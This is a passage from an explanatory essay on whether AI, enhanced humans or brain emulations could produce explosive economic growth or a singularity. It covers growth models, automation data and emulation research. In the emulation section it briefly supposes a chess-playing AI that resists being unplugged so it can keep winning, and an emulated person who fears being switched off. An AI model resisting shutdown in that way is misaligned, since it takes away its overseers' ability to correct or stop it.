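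Kremer described one accelerating process, but Robin Hanson, another economist, divided history into separate eras of hunting, farming and industry in a 2000 paper. Each era grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. He thought this weakly suggested that a new era could begin within a century, with output doubling in days. In an earlier paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he had argued that people's impatience to consume keeps investment low in the familiar slow mode of growth, while in a fast mode only the world's wealth would limit investment. There he took historical trends to suggest a later date, around 2150, for the switch to the fast mode.

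The early figures are partly guesswork because nobody kept economic accounts in 5000 BC. Researchers often estimate ancient output by multiplying a guess about population by an assumed subsistence income, so the output figures don't independently support the population figures. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that people can reasonably dispute both the data and how well accelerating models fit them. Hanson's pattern also rests on only two transitions between eras, which is very little evidence for predicting a third. A hyperbola published in 1960 also fitted past population data well, but it predicted that world population would become infinite last month.

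Kremer's mechanism is more convincing than any of the dates. It explains both why growth sped up and why it stopped accelerating when births fell. Some economists attribute growth mainly to institutions, and if they are right, adding machine workers would achieve less than his model implies.

### The last tasks

Aghion and colleagues model the economy as a long list of tasks. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, the tasks complement each other, and the scarcest ones limit total output. For example, a hospital with unlimited medicines still can't function well without people to look after the patients.

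With an elasticity of one half, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, and X₁ to X₁₀₀ are the amounts done of each. Then

output = 100 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + … + 1/X₁₀₀)

If every amount is 1, output is 100/100, or 1. If machines then do the first 99 tasks in unlimited quantities, the terms for those tasks fall to zero, only 1/X₁₀₀ is left, and output rises to 100. Better machines can't raise it further while people do the last task as they did before. If everyone freed from the other tasks moves to the last one and is just as good at it, X₁₀₀ becomes 100 and output reaches 10,000.

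| Share of tasks automated perfectly | Highest output if workers stay put | Highest output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The ceiling disappears only when machines can do everything, but this depends on the elasticity. Aghion and colleagues show that when the elasticity is exactly 1, automating enough of the tasks can produce a Type II explosion, even if people still do the rest.

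Even if output could never exceed a hundred times today's level, there could still be an enormous boom. A hundredfold rise would mean average growth of more than 30 per cent a year if it took less than about 17 years, but under 10 per cent if it took 50. Such a one-off surge is Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument for explosive growth, after accelerating returns and cheap digital workers, but they consider it the least robust. The argument assumes that machines do the automated tasks in practically unlimited amounts. By their estimate, all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force.

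The task model also helps explain why two centuries of automation have not caused explosive growth. When machines make a product cheap, people usually spend a smaller share of their income on it, as they have with food. More of the economy then consists of work that machines can't do, and that work limits how fast the whole economy can grow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so almost everything is eventually automated. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn around two-thirds of national income.

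### Two forecasts from the same model

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify these weak links, their term for the tasks that hold everything else back. They find that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The benefit comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity has risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster.

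That last number is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the gap in the private business sector could be as small as 0.1 points.

In two simulations, automation speeds up research, and research speeds up automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. People would be about 13 per cent richer in 2060 than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

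Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If even a few per cent of tasks are never automated, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at them.

The elasticity between tasks is the most important number in the debate and one of the least certain. Both simulations set it at 0.3, which means that perfect automation of all cognitive work, assumed to be a third of the economy, would raise output by a little under a fifth. At 0.5 the gain is 50 per cent, and at 0.75 output more than triples. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, but those describe how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, a different quantity because it also includes switching a task from a person to a machine.

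*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Harm could come sooner, because someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that Jones's fastest scenario now reaches 13 per cent growth by 2040. It predicts at least 30 per cent, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Bayesian Investor and Jones agree on much of the logic but disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the difficult physical and personal work, which past growth statistics can't settle.

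### Nordhaus's tests

The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked in American data for early signs of explosive growth. He defined an economic singularity as growth of more than 20 per cent a year. In his model, this happens only if information technology substitutes easily for other inputs, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. With an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10 per cent a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

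The first six rows below follow Nordhaus's revised 2017 draft, which gives the results in detail. The last two come from the final version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), as summarised in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| What an approaching explosion should produce | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Machines substitute easily for labour (elasticity above 1) | Unclear: the elasticity is close to 1 |
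| Productivity growth rises | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 |
| Owners of capital receive a growing share of income | Yes, but at the recent pace the share reaches 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information technology and software make up a growing share of capital | Yes, but they would need more than a century to dominate |
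| Gains that statisticians miss in the technology sector show up in other industries | No broad sign of this |
| Capital goods become cheap quickly | Only computers have |
| Wages grow faster and faster | No: wage growth is slowing |

Nordhaus included wages because of a surprising result in his model. Capital ends up with almost all income, but total income grows so large that wages still rise steeply, even though labour's share is tiny.

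Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". His tests are good evidence that no explosion had begun by the mid-2010s, but much weaker evidence about the decades ahead. For the two positive tests, he extended existing trends, which a self-reinforcing process would change. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation shows how little warning there might be. Its growth rates look the same for 75 years whether all tasks are eventually automated or some are left to people permanently.

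### Chips, factories and robots

Most economists' models treat all machines alike, but some machines take much longer to build than others. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes the software loop from two slower loops that would increase the supply of computing power.

In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (chip-printing machines). Better chips run more and better AI researchers, which design better chips, and this can happen without extra factories. AI companies have little training data on this work because experts pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice. Researchers must also test many ideas physically. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but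 printing as many chips as already exist takes about a year, judging by how fast Nvidia's sales have doubled.

In the chip-production loop, robots mine the raw materials, transport them, build the factories and run them. The new chips train better AI, which designs better robots, which build more factories. This loop probably comes last because it requires skilled physical work along the whole supply chain, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

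| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay | Chance that it speeds up by itself | Room for growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies | Many months | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years | 80% | 100,000-fold |

The probabilities are rough judgements that leave out regulation and war, and the room for growth is even more uncertain. Some evidence supports the estimate for chip technology. Each doubling of research effort has been followed by about five doublings in computing power per dollar, which agrees with the ratio implied by Thorstad's figures. However, that effort includes laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, so AI that does only the thinking would achieve less.

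The three types of explosion differ in which of these loops they involve. Software alone could drive the first. The second adds chip technology, and the third, which Davidson and colleagues call "full-stack", also adds chip production. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for the second and 90 per cent for the third, so a weak software loop would not rule out an intelligence explosion. Progress might begin at roughly the pace of the early 2020s and become extremely fast only after years of factory building.

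The type of explosion also affects who gains power. A software explosion would favour whoever already owns the most chips, probably a company in the United States. One that needs new factories would also involve countries important to the chip industry (Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands) and countries that can build heavy industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

Robots that can build chip factories could also build power stations, mines and more robots, and an intelligence explosion would then turn into an industrial explosion. Its speed would depend on how long the robots, and all the industry that supplies them, take to double in number. If doubling took a year, 10 million robots could become 10 billion in ten years. If it took five years, the same growth would take fifty.

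Nobody knows how quickly robots could double their numbers. Davidson and colleagues point out that fruit flies, whose brains are small biological computers, can do so in about a day. Very fast reproduction is therefore physically possible, but a fly finds its building materials ready-made in rotting fruit, while a robot needs refined metals, motors and chips that other machines must make first.

### Energy, materials and rules

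Robots can't manufacture land or ore. If machines double while land and energy do not, output might not fully double, and b would then fall below 1. With an r of 0.32, growth still accelerates if b is above 0.68, meaning that doubling the machines raises output by more than about 60 per cent. Scarcity would have to be severe to prevent this acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise this objection rarely say how severe they expect the scarcity to be.

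Nordhaus replies that technology can reduce the need for energy as fast as output rises. The energy a computer needs for each calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. But computing is an unusually favourable example. The laws of thermodynamics limit the efficiency of power stations, and Aghion and colleagues think such natural limits may constrain growth more than any shortage of intelligence.

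Physical limits must eventually end explosive growth, but it could continue for a long time first. Davidson and colleagues estimate that energy captured on Earth would allow chip production to grow 100,000-fold. Growth of 30 per cent a year would reach that limit in about 44 years.

Governments could deliberately create weak links by requiring, for example, a human doctor in every hospital ward or a human judge in every courtroom. In the task model, a few such rules covering essential work would cap output. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because governments would have to cooperate for decades while a country that defected could gain enormous wealth and perhaps military superiority. They cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology secret by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers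 took out both from the 1780s to the 1840s, until Parliament abandoned the bans.

The example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about whether a country will use the technology freely at home. Many countries have known how to build nuclear power stations for decades and have built few or none. Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls on AI to work more like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped the weapons from spreading, because AI would create far more economic value than nuclear energy and could also bring overwhelming military advantage. Military advantage is a strong reason to use AI in armies, but not in civilian settings such as kindergartens. Other writers expect institutions to set the pace of AI's effects even without new laws.

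Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including people's preference for goods and services from other people. They find none of them decisive and put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They warn that any such estimate applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### Who would buy the output?

The software entrepreneur Martin Ford described a paradox in his 2009 book *The Lights in the Tunnel*. Most ordinary jobs require much less than superintelligence, so machines would take them over well before any singularity. People without wages can't buy much, so sales would fall. Companies would then have no reason to invest in better machines, and progress towards a singularity would stop.

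This argument is flawed because lost wages don't vanish from the economy. If a factory replaces its workers and sells the same goods, the money that used to pay the workers goes to the owners, to machine makers or to customers through lower prices. The owners might buy yachts or, more importantly for growth, more robots. An economy can grow very fast even if most of its output is machines for making other machines. This happens in growth models because they assume that people invest whatever they don't spend on consumption.

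Ford disputes that assumption. In a slump, frightened savers hold cash, and companies with idle factories don't build new ones. The growth models leave this possibility out, so they can't be used to rule it out. Automation would also probably move income to rich people, who save more of it. Erdil and Besiroglu note that higher saving could speed up growth, while in Ford's account the resulting drop in consumption ends growth.

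Ford's paradox is therefore a good reason to expect crises as the economy automates, but it is probably not a permanent barrier. A government could tax the owners and give the money to everyone else, and with output soaring, even a modest tax would raise a great deal. Governments and competing companies can also buy robots, whether or not consumers are spending. A government that refused to act might face the slump Ford predicted and anger many voters.

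AI could also weaken the incentive to invent. If rivals can use AI to copy or replace each new product almost at once, its inventor has no time to profit from it. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, this can slow or even end growth if some step of research still needs people. The problem would be much smaller if machines could do every step cheaply.

### Growth, productivity and jobs in 2026

None of this is visible yet in the American growth rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises an article by Charles Jones, reports that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived during that time without changing the long-run rate. Nor did growth accelerate as computers improved, although a desktop now has about 100 million times the power of the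 best machines of the early 1970s. Perhaps growth would have slowed without these inventions.

Productivity has not taken off either, as the *Financial Times* column about Stripe's letter pointed out. Even economists' optimistic forecasts are far below explosive growth. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.7 points in response. Both forecasts came before the AI agents of 2026, so they may be too low. But reaching 30 per cent growth would take an increase about forty times as large as the higher forecast.

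Employment figures show a weak job market but no mass replacement of workers. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026). *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (*Fortune*, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a labour force of more than 160 million. Goldman also estimates that construction work connected with data centres has 319,000 more jobs than its earlier trend would imply, so data centres seem so far to have added more jobs than companies say they have cut because of AI.

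The layoff count could be too high or too low. Managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because that sounds better than admitting to poor sales. The count also leaves out companies that stop hiring junior designers without laying anyone off. Goldman does see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, where most of the work is done on a screen.

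Full automation would also have to include the work of electricians, nurses and miners. Until robots can do most of that work, AI could put many office workers out of a job and still raise growth by only a few percentage points. Robots are still far from doing so. Even the AI industry needs hundreds of thousands of people to build its data centres.

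## Enhanced humans, networks and emulated brains

If AI still needs so many people, enhancing human intelligence might be a quicker route to the singularity. In 1993, Vinge argued that building on human minds should be easier than "figuring out what we really are" and then making machines with the same abilities. He saw a possible precedent in biologist Lynn Margulis's view that partnerships between organisms drive much of evolution.

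Vinge assumes that engineers have to understand people before they can match them, which has turned out to be false. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and metal frames instead of feathers and muscles. Evolution's solutions are also hard to build on. For example, nobody can copy a skill from one brain to another, while a developer can copy a trained model in minutes.

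### Chess teams

Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, to encourage research on amplification. Kasparov introduced games of this kind in 1998, the year after he lost a match to Deep Blue. Between 2005 and 2008, players in eight large online "freestyle" tournaments could use any help they liked.

Two amateurs from New Hampshire won the first freestyle chess tournament with three ordinary computers and four chess programs. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), their opponents included grandmasters who had powerful computers and were rated about 1,000 points higher. At that gap, the weaker player would almost never win without help. Since both sides had computers, the amateurs probably won because they used theirs better. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages*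 reports that people on such teams ruled out some moves so that the programs could spend their time on others, and compared the advice of different programs.

Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, writes that the teams of those years outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* gives more mixed evidence. It compares 850 performances by teams with about as many by computers from the same period, using a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate the moves. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched that program's choice of move, but computers made slightly smaller errors on average. Some of those computers had more time, which makes the comparison unfair to the teams. On the other hand, a team that consults several programs may be more likely to choose moves that other programs would also choose.

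The human contribution was already shrinking. In the second tournament, a program called Rybka came third without human help, one place behind a team made up of Rybka and its programmer, as ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports. In 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* that programs had for years been too strong for human help to make sense. Programs have also taken over the job of choosing between programs. Researchers at DeepMind combined up to ten chess systems, which took over from one another when one got stuck, and the combination played better than the company's AlphaZero did alone.

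So people remained useful for roughly a decade after a computer first beat the world champion in a match. In that time, amplification worked as Vinge had hoped, since two amateurs with computers played better than any unaided human. But the computers supplied most of the ability and kept improving, while the people stayed much the same.

### Choosing embryos

Biological methods could enhance people directly. In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs and reads each embryo's DNA. It adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as intelligence, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest score for implantation.

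In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ if the genetic score captured all the genetic effects that simply add up. They assumed a standard deviation of about 7.5 points among embryos from the same parents. The best of ten embryos lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5).

| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain in IQ points |
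|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain. Hanson makes the general point that people use the easiest improvements first, so each further one is harder. Real gains would also be much smaller than those in the table, because existing scores capture only a small part of the genetic differences between embryos. If a score had a correlation of 0.3 with the true differences, choosing from ten embryos would add about 3.5 points instead of 11.5.

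Repeated selection could achieve more, but it depends on making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which is not an established technique. If scientists could do this with cells from the best embryos, they could breed several generations in a laboratory without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could add up to 65 IQ points. Nobody knows what an IQ score would mean at that level, or whether the same genetic variants would still help.

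Even then, a child conceived in 2027 would be unlikely to start a research career before about 2050. A country that used embryo selection widely might eventually have many more exceptional scientists, which would speed up its research. But with ordinary selection, their abilities would still be within the human range. Embryo selection is too slow to matter as a route to a singularity unless AI stalls for decades.

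### Connecting brains to computers

A brain implant would help the user straight away. It records electrical signals from neurons, and software translates them into an action, such as moving a cursor. Vinge thought even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second.

Implants have not reached the lower figure in everyday use. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in 2024 that its first patient, a paralysed man, controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, while its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. In 2023, researchers at Stanford enabled a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly to produce 62 words a minute with an implant, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. In 2025, a team at the University of California, Davis, gave a man with motor neurone disease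 a synthetic voice that had almost no delay and let him change his intonation.

These remarkable medical results restore abilities that most people already have. Superhuman ability would need more than a faster connection. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculated in a 2025 paper that people produce only about 10 bits of information per second when typing, talking or playing a video game. A keyboard can already carry that much. If the brain's processing sets the limit, a faster connection to a computer won't help a healthy person think.

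An implant could get round the limit if it joined the processing inside the brain instead of reading out the result. Vinge considered this far harder, because inserting a grid of electrodes into a fully formed brain is not enough. He suggested placing the electrodes in animal embryos, so that the brain would grow around them. Today's chips usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time, according to Schons, which is about one in every 86 million neurons in a human brain, and the needles damage the tissue they pass through. For now, talking to an AI model adds far more to a healthy person's abilities than an implant does.

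### Organisations and the internet

A group is superhuman in a modest sense if it can do things no member could do alone. For example, no individual could have made the wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord that appeared in September 2026. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes how seven electron microscopes ran for a year, AI assembled the images, and specialists from several institutions labelled the cells. Bostrom's collective superintelligence would have to be far more capable than any such group.

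A group can be superhuman in either sense without being aware of anything. An airline has accurate information about its aircraft and its bank balance, and it can pursue profit for decades while all its employees are replaced. It has self-information and a good deal of autonomy, though hardly anyone thinks it feels pain. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if consciousness is purely physical, the United States is probably conscious, because it takes in information, monitors itself and responds to its surroundings much as an animal does. Most people find this absurd, but the country's ability to build rockets doesn't depend on whether he is right. Even Vinge, discussing networks in 1993, wrote that it might only "seem" as if people's artifacts had suddenly awakened.

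Vinge wanted software that would work like rules of order, letting groups use each member's expertise without egos getting in the way. Three decades of such software have not replaced meetings, but the more basic obstacle is that a network can't add people indefinitely. Vinge (2010) noted that the number of people in a network is limited to a few billion, while the machine part has much more room to grow. Once most of the new members are machines, most of the extra ability comes from AI. Networks of people, now including the internet, have contributed to accelerating change for centuries, but they are unlikely to cause a singularity without AI.

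Vinge (2005) hoped that amplification and networks would make a singularity safer, because researchers could keep up with events and many thoughtful people could watch over them. His friend Mike Gannis objected that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, while a newly designed machine might not. Vinge accepted this as a real danger. He proposed encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military work, and spreading the benefits as widely as possible. Wide sharing is easier with networks than with implants or embryo selection, which could easily begin as advantages for a few rich people.

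### Mapping a brain

Whole brain emulation would copy a brain instead of improving it. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines an emulation as a computer model that aims to match a brain's parts and their interactions at a chosen level of detail. Researchers have to map the brain's wiring, work out how its neurons behave and run the model on a computer. Nobody knows yet how much detail an emulation needs.

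To map the wiring, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice. Sometimes it breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, so people have to check the result.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | All of it, since 1986 |
| Fruit fly | 166,700, including the nerve cord | All of it |
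| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of the visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex |

According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the piece of mouse brain contains 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Before removing it, the researchers recorded the activity of 76,000 of its cells while the mouse watched video clips. Data that combine wiring and activity are the most useful kind for an emulation.

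Checking has been the most expensive step. Schons says that checking a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or a year's work for 1.4 million people. Google's tracing software PATHFINDER cuts the human work about 80-fold. Another method swells the tissue to around twenty times its size, so that researchers can use ordinary light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Schons thinks such advances could let scientists map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, compared with a 2023 estimate of up to 17 years and billions of dollars.

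### From map to working model

A complete wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain. Scientists have had one for the worm *C. elegans* for forty years and still cannot emulate the worm faithfully, because they lack data on what its neurons do. The best recordings cover about half of the neurons for a few minutes, in a worm that can't move. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a shortage of experimental data is now the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

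Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a map of a brain's wiring gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell. In a 2024 simulation of a fly's brain, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties and scaled all the connections by a single number, found by trial and error. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation still activated the ones that control feeding. Wiring alone therefore explains some behaviour, at least in flies, whose brains differ little from one another.

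In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. Its virtual fly walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. The video attracted a lot of attention, but Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the simulation's limits. The brain model gave only simple commands, such as "turn" or "groom", and separately trained software moved the legs. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. The simulation largely left out learning, hormones and hunger.

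After the release of the male fly's map, enthusiasts posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault found that in most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect, the brain did not control the whole process from sensing to movement. The creator of one demonstration, in which a fly appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, admitted that it worked on only one track. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual flies are not conscious. He is clearly right about uploading, and his claim about consciousness is very plausible for such crude models, though no one has a test that could prove it.

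Learning is probably the hardest part to emulate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo written with help from an AI model, notes that most existing simulations have fixed connections, whereas a living brain keeps changing its own. Scientists would like to watch the same connections over hours or days to learn the rules of that change, but the best imaging methods destroy the tissue. Common drugs can alter memory and mood through slight chemical changes, so even small errors in an emulation could leave the emulated person "effectively drunk or insane".

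Schons expects a good emulation of an insect-sized brain in three to eight years if the money is available. His optimistic forecast for a human brain is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he adds that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists think it will happen, probably in a few decades. Even people who work on emulation, who have reason to be hopeful about it, don't expect a human brain emulation soon.

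### The Age of Em

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy run by emulations, which he calls ems. A company that has scanned one excellent worker can make as many copies as its computers can run. Hanson expects most ems to descend from a few hundred very productive people. Competition between copies pushes wages down until they barely cover the cost of the hardware. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, lives in virtual reality and works most of the time. The economy doubles every month or so, which would be the next of his growth eras, and biological people live off their investments. The age might last only a year or two, but a typical em would experience it as a thousand years or more.

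Hanson uses ordinary economics to derive these consequences, and the central one is convincing. If employers can copy workers cheaply, the supply of labour can grow as fast as the supply of machines. For this to happen, emulations would have to be cheap and fast, and arrive before other human-level AI.

The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives reasons to doubt all three. It estimates that one detailed human emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of its connections in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, running it would cost $40,000 an hour. Even if the emulation thought five times as fast as a person, the equivalent of one hour of human work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a human professional. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

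The need to keep the chips synchronized limits the emulation's speed. The emulation has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the chips must finish one update before they start the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds for each update. At a hundred times, they have one microsecond, which is about as long as a message takes to travel between chips and back, leaving no time for calculation. A thousandfold speed-up is therefore impossible on this kind of hardware.

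Current systems are much slower still. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on about 14,000 chips, with wiring partly guessed from a brain scan. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours.

These are rough estimates, and specialised chips or simpler models of neurons could greatly reduce the cost. But according to the memo, the human brain has many parts that are useless for office work, such as those that control a body. Purpose-built AI can leave those out, so it would probably still be cheaper.

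### A mind that was already awake

A good emulation of a particular person would be the most self-aware machine in any of these scenarios. It would remember that person's childhood, recognise her friends and insist that it was conscious. Because the emulation would reproduce the organisation of a brain, Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one at a time applies to it more directly than to any language model, although theorists who think consciousness depends on biology would still deny that it felt anything.

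This scenario differs from one in which a machine becomes self-aware. If the emulation is conscious, that is because its makers copied a conscious person. Its awareness doesn't emerge from growing intelligence, since it is no more intelligent than that person was. It also starts with that person's goals, so it doesn't need to discover new ones.

One of those goals would be to stay alive. The chess robot resists being unplugged only so that it can win more games, but an emulated woman might be terrified of being switched off, for the same evolutionary reasons as anyone else. So the machine in the films, which fears death and resents its masters, resembles an emulated human more than an AI system trained from scratch, though an emulated human would also have human reasons to be kind.

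Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic models, assembled from data on many brains, without any individual's memories or personality. If such a model were conscious, it would in a sense be waking for the first time, although its designers would have copied its capacity for consciousness from human brains. Early versions would also contain mistakes. Researchers might have to switch on hundreds of confused or suffering minds before they made one that worked, and they might not be able to tell which ones suffered.

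### What AI changes

AI has overtaken embryo selection and brain implants as a source of extra intellectual ability. It is also the greatest success of Vinge's original idea, since hundreds of millions of people now use AI models to amplify their work. In most research, a person with AI still does better than AI alone. OpenAI's agents, for example, still needed frequent human help with longer tasks in August. Chess players working with computers eventually lost their advantage over computers alone. If the same happens in research, it may happen sooner than it did in chess, because the agents are improving quickly.

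Emulation could still benefit from AI, which has already made tracing neurons far cheaper. Schons doubts that AI will speed up all of the project's dozens of steps equally, because many involve living or preserved tissue. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain for scanning takes several weeks. According to the memo, a first human emulation would take at least six months even with superintelligent help, and more realistically over a year. Human emulations could therefore arrive decades earlier than Schons forecasts, but only after AI had transformed research.

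## Gradual change without a turning point

Every route so far has a turning point that people could identify afterwards, such as the day an AI company automates its last research task or someone switches on an emulated brain. Other writers expect no such moment. They think technology will keep changing faster, or that people will gradually lose influence. Most of them use "singularity" to mean accelerating change, if they use the word at all.

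### Kurzweil's law

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best known of these writers. His *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004) describes a feedback loop that began with life. Evolution created humans, who created technology and now use it to create better technology. Each stage supplies the methods for the next, so each goes faster than the last.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, drew a startling conclusion from this. The twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the time. Kurzweil thought that the pace was doubling every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the starting pace, the second at four times and so on, the total is

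10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

If the pace rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start of each decade, the total is about 14,800 years. But nobody knows how to measure "a year of progress", so the doubling is hard to check.

Kurzweil's most famous evidence is a chart of milestones in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which helped to popularise the word "singularity", according to Fortune (2026). The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number by ten. The milestones run from the origin of life to the personal computer. More than a billion years separate the first few, about five thousand years separate farming from writing, and roughly seventy separate the telephone from the computer. The points lie close to a straight line.

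Kurzweil's dates come mostly from the falling price of computing, not from the chart. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account, reports his two main forecasts: by 2029 AI will match people at everything they can do, and by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

In his book, Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 calculations a second, so ten billion brains would perform 10^26. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars, his guess at yearly spending in 2045, would then buy a billion times the computing power of all human brains.

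If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by only a little more than three years. The choice of a billion matters more. Kurzweil could equally have chosen a million, which would have put the singularity about ten years earlier. The calculation also treats computing power as intelligence, although the same chips can run good or bad software.

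### What the curves can't show

Critics objected first to the choice of milestones. Anyone can produce a straight line on Kurzweil's chart by remembering recent events in more detail than old ones. Suppose a woman lists the notable events of the last ten years of her life:

| Event | Days ago | Days until the next event |
|---|---|---|
| She changes career | 3,650 | 3,285 |
| She moves house | 365 | 329 |
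| She goes on holiday | 36 | 32 |
| She has dinner with an old friend | 4 | 3.6 |
| She loses her keys | 0.4 | – |

On logarithmic scales these points form an almost straight line, and extending it would give her several notable events a minute by this evening. Her life seems to have sped up only because she has forgotten most of the dinners and lost keys of ten years ago. The writer Kevin Kelly pointed out in 2006 that a chart like Kurzweil's, drawn in any earlier century, would have shown a singularity at about the time it was drawn.

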